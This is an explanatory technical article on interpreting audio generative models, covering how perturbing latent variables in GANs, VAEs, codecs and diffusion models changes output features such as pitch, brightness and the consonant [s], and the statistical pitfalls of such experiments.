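# Interpretability of audio generative models: mapping latent variation to output features

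## Latent spaces in audio generators and the mapping question

An audio generative model is a neural network that produces sound, such as a drum hit, a spoken word, or a few minutes of music. Most of these models build the sound from a latent, a compact internal code that is either a vector (a short list of numbers) or a sequence of vectors. A decoder turns the latent into a waveform, the series of amplitude values that a loudspeaker plays. The set of all possible latents is the latent space. Researchers study how a model organises sound by moving a latent through this space and measuring how the output changes.

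In *Learning Disentangled Representations of Timbre and Pitch for Musical Instrument Sounds*, Luo, Agres and Herremans (2019) trained a model on the first half second of 1,885 recorded notes from twelve instruments. The model describes each note with two lists of sixteen numbers, one for pitch and one for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from an oboe playing the same pitch. The researchers then took notes they had kept out of training, changed only the thirteenth timbre number, and decoded them again. Lowering that number made the notes brighter, and raising it made them darker. They measured brightness by the spectral centroid, the amplitude-weighted mean frequency of the sound. When they moved the number two standard deviations each way, the centroids at the two ends differed significantly for every instrument. The training labels identified pitch and instrument but not brightness,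 so the researchers found this control only after training.

This result is modest because a significance test on two groups shows only that their averages differ, and some individual notes may have hardly changed. The output was also a spectrogram (a chart of energy over time and frequency) rather than a finished waveform. The test covered only the centroid, so it could not show whether loudness changed along with brightness.

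Several groups want to map latent variation to audio features. Interpretability researchers want to know whether pitch, tempo and timbre have identifiable locations inside these networks or are spread across them in a form that resists decomposition, which McCallum and Grierson (2026) describe as an open question in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*. Musicians and sound designers want to play the models as instruments. *Latent Terrain* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes instrument makers who drop the encoder and feed the decoder latents from their own controllers. They usually explore the space "blindly" because its axes do not correspond to familiar musical controls. In *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026), designers also relate latent positions to sounds by repeated trial. Phoneticians and bioacousticians can use the same experiments to study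 speech and bird calls. If a network trained only on recordings learns a latent direction for a contrast, that contrast can be recovered from the sound without labels.

### Where the latent sits

What a researcher can vary depends on how the model makes sound, and five designs cover most of the field.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has the simplest arrangement. One network, the generator, turns a random vector into a sound. A second, the discriminator, scores how real a sound seems, and training adjusts the generator until its output scores well. WaveGAN, which Donahue, McAuley and Puckette introduced in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018), starts from 100 numbers, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. Its first layer spreads them over 16 positions in time, and each of the next five layers multiplies the number of positions by four, giving 16,384 samples, slightly more than a second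 of audio. Each of the 100 numbers can affect the whole sound. WaveGAN has no encoder, so there is no direct way to find the latent vector for an existing recording.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) does have one. Its encoder compresses a recording into a latent and its decoder reconstructs the recording from it. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

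Here q(z|x) is the distribution of latents that the encoder assigns to a recording x, p(z) is a fixed prior, usually a bell curve centred on zero, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far q(z|x) departs from p(z). The penalty pulls latents towards the prior, so that a latent drawn from the prior has a fair chance of decoding into a plausible sound. *Autoencoders for music sound modeling* (2018) compared autoencoders on musical sounds and found that increasing the penalty's weight β made the latent dimensions less correlated with one another but also made reconstruction less accurate.

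RAVE, a 2021 model for real-time synthesis, is the most used by instrument makers of the VAEs that Zheng and colleagues list. It represents a sound as a sequence of latent vectors, one for every 2,048 audio samples, or about 21 a second at the usual rate of 44,100 samples per second. A researcher who wants to change one latent dimension must therefore also decide whether to change it throughout the sound or only at certain moments.

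A neural codec is an encoder and decoder whose latents come from a finite vocabulary. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes a version of EnCodec that divides music into 50 frames a second. The encoder produces a vector for each frame. The codec finds the nearest entry in a table of 2,048 vectors, subtracts it, and repeats the process on the remainder with three more tables of the same size. Each frame is then represented by four table indices, which makes 200 tokens a second. The early tables carry most of the signal's energy, and the later ones refine it. A codec latent therefore cannot vary continuously while remaining within the vocabulary, because the smallest possible change is to swap one entry for another. A codec only reproduces its input, so composing something new requires a separate generator.

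One such generator is a latent diffusion or flow model, which starts from noise and refines it into a latent. During training of a flow model, the trainers mix a clean latent z with random noise ε in varying proportions,

z(t) = (1 − t) · ε + t · z,

and the network's task is to predict the difference z − ε from the mixture. To generate, the model starts from pure noise at t = 0 and follows its own predictions in steps to t = 1, and a decoder then turns the finished latent into sound. Each step revises the latent for the entire excerpt. In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a family of models whose latents have 256 numbers per vector and about 10.76 vectors a second, which comes to roughly 83,000 numbers for half a minute of stereo music. A researcher can change the starting noise or the finished latent, and these are different experiments. A change to the finished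 latent tests only the decoder. A change to the noise passes through every refinement step first, where the network may amplify or undo it.

The autoregressive token model has no single global latent. MusicGen, a text-to-music model from 2023, predicts the EnCodec tokens just described from left to right, basing each prediction on the text prompt and the tokens so far. Modrzejewski and colleagues calculate that a 30-second clip takes 1,503 steps, and randomness can enter at each one. In 2018, Donahue and colleagues raised a similar difficulty about older autoregressive models that predicted raw waveforms sample by sample, which had no compact latent space to explore continuously or interpolate in. With token models, researchers therefore vary activations, the values that units inside the network take while the model processes or generates a sound. Networks in the other four families also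 have activations, so experiments on activations carry over to them, at least in form.

### The question in symbols

Let z be the latent, G the part of the model that turns it into sound, and x = G(z) the output. Let f be a procedure that measures one feature of a sound, and y = f(x) the result. The mapping question is how y changes with z, where

y = f(G(z)).

The same composition of a generator and a separate scoring function appears in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), where the outputs are pictures of faces and the scores are for properties such as age. For a latent direction d and a distance α, the effect of one latent perturbation is

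Δy = f(G(z + αd)) − f(G(z)).

In the brightness experiment, d has a one in the thirteenth timbre position and zeros elsewhere, α is plus or minus two, and f computes the centroid. G is a deep network, so the effect may differ between a bassoon and a trumpet, or change sign further along the line. If G and f were both linear, Δy would be the same from every starting point and proportional to α, so a single measurement would be enough to predict it for any sound and any α.

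Typical codecs and autoencoders are trained mainly to reconstruct recordings well, and nothing in that training requires the mapping to be orderly. There is still some evidence of order. *On the Geometry of Music Bandwidth Extension in Latent Spaces* (2026) cites earlier findings that VAEs place sounds in ways that reflect how listeners judge timbre, and that speech models can separate the voice source from the filtering of the vocal tract.

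The researcher chooses the function f, which is not part of the model. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) estimated pitch with a neural pitch tracker and sorted the results into 66 bins. McCallum and Grierson used a probabilistic tracker and kept the median pitch of the steadiest 100 milliseconds in a four-second clip. Both studies report on "pitch", but their versions of f may disagree on a chord or a breathy vocal.

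A poor f can also look like a fault in G. When Luo and colleagues moved notes from one instrument's region of timbre space to another's, a classifier found the pitch unchanged for every pair of instruments except those that started from the piano. For those pairs, its F-score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.958 to between 0.750 and 0.791. The model may have shifted the pitch, but the score cannot distinguish this from a classifier error. The researchers point out that the piano's range exceeds that of the target instruments, so the classifier may have failed on combinations it had no examples of, such as a cello playing far above its range.

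Entanglement means that one latent direction changes several output features, or that one feature depends on several directions. Its absence is called disentanglement. Researchers also apply the term to activations. McCallum and Grierson found that 73% of units in RAVE decoders processing natural audio tracked at least three of four features (pitch, tempo, centroid and bandwidth) more closely than expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from the features themselves. Transposing a note upwards while keeping its overtones in the same proportions raises its centroid along with its pitch, regardless of which network produced it. A finding of entanglement therefore depends on which features the researcher chose to measure.

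### Prediction, intervention and mechanism

The claim that a latent direction "encodes brightness" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that brightness can be predicted from the latent, that changing the latent changes the brightness, or that the model uses that direction to compute brightness.

The usual tool for prediction is a probe, a small model trained to predict an output feature from latents or activations. Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on their timbre and pitch codes. In the version of the model with every instrument label available, the timbre code predicted the instrument with an F-score of 1.000 and the pitch with 0.028. The pitch code predicted the pitch with 0.966, but it also predicted the instrument with 0.197. The researchers attribute this last score to the dataset, in which the piano covers every pitch and the other instruments cover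 fewer, so some pitches indicate the piano.

Training can also make output features predictable from the latent by design. *Stable Audio 3* trains its autoencoder together with two linear regressors that use the latent to predict the energy in each pitch class and the level difference between the stereo channels. A later probe that recovers those features confirms that the training worked, so it would be odd to present the result as a discovery about how such models organise themselves.

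Intervention means changing z and measuring y again, as in the brightness experiment. Paek and colleagues first trained linear probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a latent as a combination of a few active features. They then intervened by adding a probe's weights to those features to shift the sound towards a chosen pitch, loudness or brightness. In the chorale excerpt they show, the target property changed and the others stayed mostly the same.

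A probe can predict an audio feature well from a latent coordinate that does not control that feature. Suppose the bright notes in a collection are also the loud ones. A probe could then predict brightness well on every recording in the collection using only a coordinate that controls loudness, yet moving that coordinate alone might not change brightness.

Claims about mechanism are the hardest of these to support. In a GAN with no other input, every difference between two outputs must come from z, so some movements of z should change the brightness. A large enough push in almost any direction may also drive the decoder into harsh noise, which raises the centroid even if that direction plays no role in how the model normally sets brightness. To show such a role, a researcher has to trace the change through the layers and find activations that carry it and that later layers use. Activation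 patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, tests for that use directly. Identifiability is a further difficulty: the data and the training objective may not determine the latent axes uniquely, in which case a retrained model could produce equally good notes without any brightness coordinate.

McCallum and Grierson recorded activations throughout the RAVE decoder and correlated them with acoustic features, but they state that this establishes association, "not functional importance". A unit whose activation correlates with pitch may be responding to another property that varies with pitch in the recordings. McCallum and Grierson leave the decisive experiment, disabling the units and measuring how the sound changes, to future work.

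## Choosing which latent directions to vary

To perturb a latent, a researcher must first choose the direction d. A 128-dimensional latent has 128 coordinates and infinitely many directions that combine them, so it is impossible to try them all. Methods for choosing d differ mainly in what they use: the coordinates themselves, a set of recordings, labels for an output feature, or derivatives of the network.

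### Coordinates and principal components

The simplest choice is to vary a single coordinate, which changes the latent z to z + αe_k, where e_k points along coordinate k. This needs no data or labels, and it sometimes works. Luo, Agres and Herremans found a single coordinate that controls brightness, and researchers have linked a single variable of a speech-trained WaveGAN to the consonant [s]. But ordinary training may not fix the latent axes, so an audio feature may not match any one coordinate.

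Many coordinates may also do almost nothing. If a coordinate in a VAE improves reconstruction by less than it adds to the KL penalty, training pushes the encoder's mean and variance for it towards those of the prior for every recording, until the coordinate carries no information about the input (posterior collapse). In *RAVE*, Caillon and Esling (2021) trained one model on about 30 hours of string recordings and another on about 44 hours of speech, each with 128 coordinates. On test recordings, only 16 coordinates of the strings model and 9 of the speech model had an average KL divergence above 0.1. Most coordinates were below 0.01.

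Principal component analysis (PCA) can shorten the list of directions by finding those along which a set of latents varies most. These are the leading eigenvectors of the latents' covariance matrix. But if a researcher samples the latents from the encoder's distributions, a collapsed coordinate is noise with the full variance of the prior, so PCA wrongly ranks it as important.

Caillon and Esling therefore replaced each random draw with the most probable latent for that recording. A collapsed coordinate then has the same value for every recording, and subtracting the average sets it to zero. They applied a singular value decomposition to the resulting table of latents, Z′ = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions, and the singular values s₁, s₂, … on the diagonal of Σ rank them. The number of directions to keep is the smallest r for which

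(s₁ + … + s_r) / (s₁ + … + s₁₂₈) ≥ f,

where f is a fidelity setting between 0 and 1. At f = 0.99, 24 directions remained for strings and 16 for speech. The researchers filled the other directions with random noise before decoding and report that this did not affect reconstruction quality, which is decent evidence that those directions matter little. At lower settings, the reconstructed speech began to lose phonemes or the speaker's identity.

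The estimated number of useful latent directions depends on the training procedure as well as the recordings. RAVE normally freezes its encoder before a second training stage, in which a discriminator helps refine the decoder. When Caillon and Esling let the encoder keep learning during that stage, the estimate rose sharply.

PCA makes the components uncorrelated across the recordings, but it does not give each one a meaning. If the loud notes in a collection are also the bright ones, the leading component will probably mix loudness and brightness. Caillon and Esling judged their 24 directions by the spectral distance between original and reconstruction, which cannot distinguish a loudness control from a brightness control. Training a smaller model shortens the list further, and Zheng and colleagues used RAVE models with 16 and 4 dimensions, but each direction can still mix several features.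 Sparse autoencoders instead learn many more candidate directions than the latent has coordinates.

A direction with high variance can also have little audible effect, because variance measures only how widely the recordings spread along the direction, and the effect also depends on how strongly the decoder responds. If a feature y changes by g for each unit moved along a direction, that direction contributes about g² times its latent variance to the variance of y. For example, a direction with variance 4 and a response of 0.1 contributes 0.04, while one with variance 0.25 and a response of 2 contributes 1, which is 25 times as much.

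In a VAE, the prior makes variance an even less precise guide. Suppose the latents as a whole match a prior with variance 1. If the encoder gives a coordinate a posterior variance of 0.1, the coordinate's means have variance 0.9. If the posterior variance is 0.01, the means have variance 0.99. The second coordinate carries about twice as much information about the recording, but ranking coordinates by the variance of their means barely separates the two.

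### Fitting a direction to a feature

When the researcher already knows which feature to control, labels can point to the direction. The procedure is to collect latents, measure the feature y for each corresponding sound, and fit a linear function by least squares:

ŷ = wᵀz + b.

The gradient of ŷ with respect to z is w, so moving z in the direction d = w/‖w‖ raises the predicted feature the most per unit distance.

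Tits, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization and Interpretation of Latent Spaces for Controlling Expressive Speech Synthesis*, fitted such functions to about 18,000 utterances that one actor had recorded in eight styles, including happy, sad and whispered. They compared three latents of eight numbers each. One came from a text-to-speech model, one from a network trained to classify the actor's styles, and one from a network trained to tell speakers apart. For the text-to-speech latent, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.76 for average F0, 0.89 for the slope of the spectrum below 500 Hz, and 0.58 for the average frequency of the second formant. (Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract, which give vowels their character.)

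The style classifier's latent gave a higher correlation on every feature the researchers list, including 0.82 for average F0. But a classifier has no decoder, so changing its latent produces no sound. A good fit alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer one latent over another for controlling output.

Tits and colleagues plotted the gradients on two-dimensional maps as a possible interface, and left using them to control speech for future work. The maps lose some of the relationship between the latent space and the features. For the text-to-speech latent, the average correlation over the fourteen listed features falls from about 0.71 in eight dimensions to 0.56 after PCA reduces them to two. The study shows that positions in the latent space predict the features, and the gradients suggest which interventions to try.

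Two things can go wrong when someone does try them. If the latent coordinates correlate with one another, w is not the direction in which real recordings move as the feature rises. That average movement is proportional to Cov(z)w, and a step along w itself may lead to latents unlike any the decoder had in training. The fitted directions for two features may also overlap. If w_b predicts brightness and w_l predicts loudness, moving along w_b changes the predicted loudness unless the two vectors are perpendicular. Subtracting the overlap gives

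d = w_b − (w_b · w_l / ‖w_l‖²) w_l,

which leaves the predicted loudness unchanged. The decoder may still change the actual loudness, because the fit only approximates it. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations instead of latents, face similar problems when they come from labelled examples.

In *Learning and controlling the source-filter representation of speech with a variational autoencoder*, Sadok, Leglaive and colleagues (2022) dealt with correlated labels by making their own examples. They first trained a VAE on about 25 hours of unlabelled speech from many speakers, with a 16-dimensional latent for each short frame. They then synthesised a few seconds of speech in which only F0 changed, and did the same for each of the first three formants. They encoded each set and ran PCA on its latents separately. Only one factor varied within each set, so they could attribute the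 spread of its latents to that factor.

Keeping 80% of the variance took four dimensions for F0, one for the first formant, and three each for the second and third. In this model, then, pitch does not lie along one latent direction. To set F0 to a target value y, the researchers used

z̃ = z − U₀U₀ᵀz + U₀g(y),

where z is centred by subtracting the mean latent of the F0 set, and the columns of U₀ are the four F0 directions. The middle term removes the latent's current position in the F0 subspace. The last term puts in a new position, which a piecewise linear function g predicts from the target in hertz. When Sadok and colleagues left out the last term, voiced speech came out as a whisper with its formants intact, although the VAE had no whispered speech in its training data.

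The subspaces are also close to perpendicular. The dot product between the first-formant direction and one of the second-formant directions was −0.21, and all the others between different factors were below 0.13 in absolute value. Two random unit vectors in 16 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.25, so the subspaces are much closer to perpendicular than chance would predict. When the researchers applied the same procedure directly to power spectra, the subspaces for different factors correlated strongly. The separation therefore appeared during training, without labels, and the researchers used the synthetic examples only to locate it.

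This is therefore the best evidence among the speech results here that a model found order unaided, but perpendicular latents do not guarantee independent sounds, so independence has to be tested by decoding. In the vowel that Sadok and colleagues show, changing F0 moved the harmonics but not the formants, and changing each formant left F0 unchanged. They also caution that each subspace comes from examples with the other factors fixed at arbitrary values, so a researcher has to check that it still works at different values. The larger restriction is that the method needs a synthesiser that can vary the feature of interest independently. Speech has such synthesisers because phoneticians have a good physical model of the voice, but it is hard to see what could be used for a whole band.

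### Directions from the decoder's Jacobian

PCA and regression use encoded recordings, and neither takes account of how the decoder responds. Its Jacobian does. This is the matrix J = ∂G/∂z, whose entries give the rate at which each output value changes with each latent coordinate. For a small step δ,

G(z + δ) ≈ G(z) + Jδ.

The latent direction that changes the output most is the unit vector d that maximises ‖Jd‖, where J is the decoder's Jacobian at the starting latent. In the singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ, the first column of V is this direction, the second column is the direction that changes the output most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Moving along v_i changes the output along u_i at the rate σ_i. The method needs a starting latent and a differentiable decoder, but no labels. *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2018) derives this result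 for generators in general, but only near the starting latent.

The size of a change in an audio waveform is a poor measure of how much the sound changes for a listener. *Automated Parameter Sensitivity Ranking in Audio Synthesis* (2026) gives two reasons: a tiny shift in phase produces a very large difference between waveforms, and changes in loudness can outweigh changes in timbre. For example, delaying a steady 1,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a millisecond gives a difference signal about 1.4 times as strong as the tone itself, though the tone sounds the same. Halving the tone's amplitude is clearly audible, but the difference signal is only 0.5 times as strong as the original tone. A Jacobian of the raw waveform would therefore rank the delay well above the change in loudness.

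The remedy is to measure change in a representation closer to hearing. If F turns a waveform into, say, a magnitude spectrogram, the Jacobian of the combined function is the product J_F J. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) uses this product to define distances in latent space through the matrix

M = Jᵀ J_Fᵀ J_F J.

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that change the chosen representation most. *Perceptual-Neural-Physical Sound Matching* (2023) builds the same kind of matrix for a synthesiser followed by an audio feature map, and *Learning to Solve Inverse Problems for Perceptual Sound Matching* (2023) decomposes it into eigenvectors. Both papers vary synthesiser settings rather than a learned latent, so they show how to do the calculation for audio but not what results it would give for a neural decoder.

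If the feature is a single number, such as the spectral centroid, the product J_F J is the gradient of that feature at z. This gradient is a local version of the regression direction w that reflects how the decoder responds at z. The feature must be differentiable, as the centroid is. This rules out a pitch tracker that sorts its results into bins, because its output stays constant within a bin and jumps between bins.

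The size of J is another obstacle. For half a minute of stereo music from a model the size of *Stable Audio 3*, J would have about 2.6 million rows and 83,000 columns, or more than 200 billion entries. Researchers therefore estimate only the leading singular vectors. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) does this for an image decoder, using a randomised method that never builds the matrix. In that decoder, the largest singular values seem to correspond to fine, high-frequency detail. If audio decoders behave similarly, the top directions might alter hiss or texture, while those that alter tempo and melody rank much lower, but this is a guess based on images.

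Directions computed from a model's Jacobian change from one latent to the next. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) computes a local set of directions from the Jacobian between a noisy input and an internal layer, and finds that different prompts produce different geometries. A Jacobian direction that raises the pitch of one note is therefore no evidence of a pitch direction for the whole model. To establish one, a researcher would have to repeat the calculation at many latents and compare the results.

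### Posterior components in diffusion models

Manor and Michaeli (2024), in *Zero-Shot Unsupervised and Text-Based Audio Editing Using DDPM Inversion*, found directions in AudioLDM2, a text-to-audio diffusion model, from its uncertainty about the clean latent. At each step of generation, the network estimates the clean latent from a noisy one. Many clean latents could have led to the same noisy latent, and the best estimate is their average. The posterior is the distribution of these possible clean latents, which differs from the distribution a VAE's encoder produces. Its principal components are the directions in which the plausible clean latents differ most.

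These components also come from a Jacobian, but that of the denoiser. If y is a clean latent x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the denoiser returns the exact average, then

Cov[x | y] = σ² · ∂E[x | y]/∂y.

To find the leading eigenvectors, Manor and Michaeli nudged the noisy latent by a small random vector, ran the network, and recorded how the estimate moved. They rescaled that movement, used it as the next nudge, and repeated this 50 times, which added about six seconds of computing time for a 30-second clip. At chosen steps, they then added γ√λ·v to the network's estimate, where v is an eigenvector, λ is its eigenvalue and γ sets the strength. Since √λ is the standard deviation along v, the change is larger in directions where the estimate is less certain.

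For a real recording, they first recovered a sequence of noise vectors that made the model reproduce it, so any difference in the new output came from the perturbation. In one song, the first component made the singer more prominent and the lead guitar less so, and the second changed the balance between the singer and the drums. Other components changed a singer's vibrato, altered a melody, or made a plain drum beat syncopated.

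The researchers also tried random directions of the same length, a useful control for many studies of latent directions. At the same strength, the random directions caused almost imperceptible changes, and at greater strength they degraded the sound. The components' effects therefore depend on their direction, not only on the size of the change. However, the comparison consists of a few illustrated examples, and the researchers described the changes by listening rather than by measuring features.

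The stage of generation also matters. AudioLDM2 ran for 200 steps here, counted down from pure noise, and the researchers used only components from step 135 or below. Before that point, the model's prediction is so uncertain that no small set of directions dominates, and the search for eigenvectors converges poorly. Components from later in generation affect shorter stretches of sound.

A user cannot know in advance what a component will do, or whether any component will do what they want. Each set of components applies to one recording and one step, so a component that isolates the singer in one song may not exist in another. The component that trades singer for guitar also combines two changes. The components show which variations of a given piece of music are plausible under the model, and they help users find variations that are hard to describe in a prompt. They are weak evidence that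 the model has a general control for vocals.

### Directions that training puts there

A developer can avoid the search by training the model so that a chosen coordinate carries a chosen attribute. An attribute-regularised autoencoder does this by adding a term to the training loss. A simple version is γ(z_k − a)², where z_k is the chosen coordinate, a is the measured attribute, such as brightness, and γ is the term's weight. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a related approach in timbre VAEs, which are trained using listeners' ratings of how dissimilar sounds seem, so that movements through the latent space correspond to perceived changes. In a conditioned autoencoder, the decoder takes the attribute as a separate input c and computes G(z, c).

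When training assigns brightness to a latent coordinate, finding it there afterwards shows only that the training worked, as with the regressors in *Stable Audio 3*. That is enough for a musician, but it is not evidence that a model would encode brightness in its own coordinate without that training.

Cameron and Blackwell (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Space Structure in Timbre VAEs*, compared one unconditioned and two conditioned versions of the same model. They used 1,771 spectrograms of single electric-guitar notes at 23 pitches. Each spectrogram had one of 19 timbre descriptors, which corresponded to guitar effects, at an intensity of 25, 50, 75 or 100%. All three versions had a latent of 128 numbers and the same training schedule. The unsupervised version received only spectrograms. The descriptor version also received the pitch and the descriptor, scaled by its intensity. The perceptual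 version also received the pitch, along with seven continuous measures, including brightness, roughness and warmth.

| Measure of the latent space (higher is better) | Unsupervised | Descriptor labels | Perceptual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of descriptors (silhouette) | −0.0302 | −0.0384 | −0.0134 |
| Cluster purity | 0.1016 | 0.1090 | 0.1383 |
| Compactness of each descriptor | 0.0525 | 0.0530 | 0.0630 |
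| Separation of intensity levels (silhouette) | −0.0135 | −0.0152 | −0.0100 |
| Separation of descriptors at a fixed pitch (silhouette) | 0.0531 | 0.0256 | 0.0777 |
| Consistency across pitches | 0.3354 | 0.2056 | 0.3782 |
| Straightness of the path as intensity rises | 0.5908 | 0.5346 | 0.5703 |
| Evenness of steps between intensity levels | 0.8671 | 0.8726 | 0.8754 |

The perceptual version scored best on seven of the eight measures, while the descriptor version scored below the unsupervised one on five. Cameron and Blackwell conclude that continuous perceptual features organise the latent space better than labels, which are too coarse to distinguish one "bright" sound from another.

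The order of the three versions is clearer than the size of the improvement. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and compares a sound's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Every silhouette score in the table is close to zero, so the groups overlap heavily in all three versions. Compactness is 1/(1 + the average distance between sounds with the same descriptor), so it rises if a model places all its latents closer together. Some of the perceptual version's 20% advantage in compactness could come from scale alone.

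A conditioned model is also hard to judge by its latent, because the decoder receives the descriptor as a separate input and the latent no longer needs to carry it. A latent with little descriptor information could mean that the conditioning worked as intended, which may partly explain the drop from 0.0531 to 0.0256 at a fixed pitch. Testing this would require holding the latent z fixed, changing the descriptor c, and measuring the sound. The eight measures do not test this because they apply only to encoded latents.

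The latent spaces of all three versions grouped sounds mainly by pitch and secondarily by timbre. Pitch labels could have contributed to this arrangement in the conditioned versions, but the unsupervised version had no labels, so its latent space can show what a model learns without them.

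## How far to move a latent variable

Once a researcher has a direction d, the next choice is the distance α. If the feature y responds smoothly, its change is

Δy = gα + ½hα² + …,

where g is the slope at the starting latent and h is the curvature. For small α the first term dominates, so the experiment measures local sensitivity near a sound that the model normally makes. The trouble is that the change may be smaller than the measurement error. A large step gives a clear effect, but it mixes in the curvature and may take the latent to a region that training never covered. Measuring at +α and −α and halving the difference removes the curvature term but does nothing about the second problem.

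Small steps also require many outputs when the feature is either present or absent, because most outputs stay the same. Suppose a consonant appears in 7% of outputs and a small step raises that to 12%. A researcher would need about 540 outputs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If a large step raises the rate to 87%, ten outputs in each condition would probably be enough.

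### Beguš's experiment on [s]

In *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, Beguš (2020) used very large steps. He trained WaveGAN on 5,463 clips from TIMIT, a corpus of American English speech. Of these, 4,930 began with p, t or k followed by a vowel, as in "pit", and the other 533 had an [s] in front, as in "spit".

After training, Beguš generated 3,800 outputs and marked by hand the 271 (7.13%) that contained [s]. He then fitted several logistic regressions that predicted the presence of [s] from WaveGAN's 100 latent variables, which lie between −1 and 1 in training. The regressions gave similar results, with a clear drop after the top seven variables, though he calls the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations* (2023) applied the same method to nasal sounds and also kept seven variables.

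To check that these variables control [s], Beguš set all seven to 1 or −1, whichever value the regression associated with [s], and left the rest random. Of 100 outputs, 73 contained [s] or something like it. Changing a single variable within the training range had much less effect. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) follow one variable, z₁₁, through the generator's layers and report only a "modest increase" in [s] when z₁₁ is −1. With z₁₁ at −15, [s] appeared in 87 of 100 outputs, and at −25, in 96.

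Beguš also moved each of the seven variables from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5, holding the other 99 fixed. He did this from 29 random starting points and measured the hiss of the [s] until it disappeared. The hiss faded gradually and vanished at values that varied between starting points. Because the vowel could also have become quieter, he compared the peak intensity of the hiss with that of the vowel. The hiss weakened relative to the vowel for every variable except z₇₄. Beyond about ±3.5, the amplitude of the hiss hardly changed.

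### How far outside the training range −15 is

A variable drawn uniformly from (−1, 1) has an average square of 1/3. A typical latent with 100 such variables therefore has norm √(100/3) ≈ 5.8, and no latent in the training range has a norm above √100 = 10. Setting z₁₁ to −15 and leaving the others random gives

√(225 + 99/3) ≈ 16.1.

In a typical training latent, z₁₁ contributes about 1% of the squared norm. At −15 it contributes about seven eighths of it.

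A latent can have an ordinary norm and still be unusual. At z₁₁ = −4.5 the norm is about 7.3, well below 10, but that value of z₁₁ never occurs in training. Even the test with seven variables at ±1 uses an unusual latent. Its norm is about 6.2, but a random draw would put all seven variables within 0.1 of those settings less than once in a billion times. The 73% rate is therefore evidence about an extreme corner of the training range, not about typical behaviour.

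### Why extreme outputs can look clean

The generator's architecture can explain why the outputs become so consistent. Every layer of WaveGAN's generator except the last is followed by a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer is followed by tanh, which squeezes its input into the range −1 to 1. Donahue and colleagues removed batch normalisation, so the remaining operations are linear maps with constant offsets.

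Let t be the value of z₁₁. Unit i in the first layer computes

hᵢ = max(0, aᵢ + wᵢt),

where wᵢ is the weight on z₁₁, and aᵢ collects the contributions of the other 99 variables and the offset. For small t, whether the unit is on depends on aᵢ, so the effect of z₁₁ depends on the other variables. Once |t| exceeds |aᵢ/wᵢ|, the sign of wᵢt alone decides. For example, take wᵢ = 0.5 and let aᵢ vary between −2 and 2 from one latent to another. At t = 1, the unit is on for some latents and off for others. At t = 15, it is on for all of them, with a value between 5.5 and 9.5.

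Past its switching point, each first-layer unit is either zero or affine in t, meaning a constant plus a multiple of t. The second layer adds up affine functions, which gives more affine functions, and the same argument applies to its ReLUs. There are finitely many units, so the switching eventually stops. Just before the final tanh, each audio sample then has the form

u = p + qt.

The constant p still depends on the other 99 variables, but the slope q does not, apart from exceptional cases where a unit's own slope is exactly zero. The other variables now only add a constant to the effect of z₁₁, and their relative share shrinks as |t| grows. The tanh then pushes samples with a nonzero slope towards 1 or −1. This fits Beguš's finding that, at −25, the hiss reached the maximum amplitude in every output that contained [s].

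*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the corresponding result for an input scaled up from the origin, which eventually stays in one linear region. The result does not specify how far the input must be scaled. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that ReLU networks trained on regression tasks became almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the training range. Its proof covers very wide two-layer networks, and its experiments include deeper ones, but neither concerns a GAN. In WaveGAN, setting z₁₁ to −15 did not fully determine whether the output contained [s]. Of the 100 outputs, 13 still had no [s], and their inputs differed from the rest only in the other latent variables.

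The derivation also does not automatically apply to decoders with smooth activation functions, such as GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output grew in both directions, although GELU itself approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other.

### Do extremes reveal what a variable does?

In *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) set the latent codes of a model of sperm-whale clicks to extreme values. They argue that this makes a code's main effect easier to identify. Training ties the codes to output properties only loosely, so several effects overlap inside the training range. Beyond that range, they write, the "primary associated effect begins to dominate".

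In the speech experiment, Beguš compared the spectrum of the hiss of [s] across the seven variables. The spectra generally did not differ significantly just before the [s] disappeared, but some of the variables gave clearly different spectra at the strongest settings, mostly ±4.5. He concludes that the seven variables jointly control whether [s] occurs and that each probably controls particular properties of its sound.

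The objection is that these outputs describe behaviour the model never shows in normal use. The generator never received z₁₁ = −15 in training, and the discriminator never scored the result, so training did not directly shape the output there. The ReLU argument strengthens the objection, because interactions fade for any coordinate that moves far enough, whether or not it has a special role. Hein and colleagues show that ReLU classifiers can be misleading in a similar way, becoming almost certain of one class in nearly every direction far from the training data. A consistent output at −15 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and so are spectral differences that appear only at the extremes.

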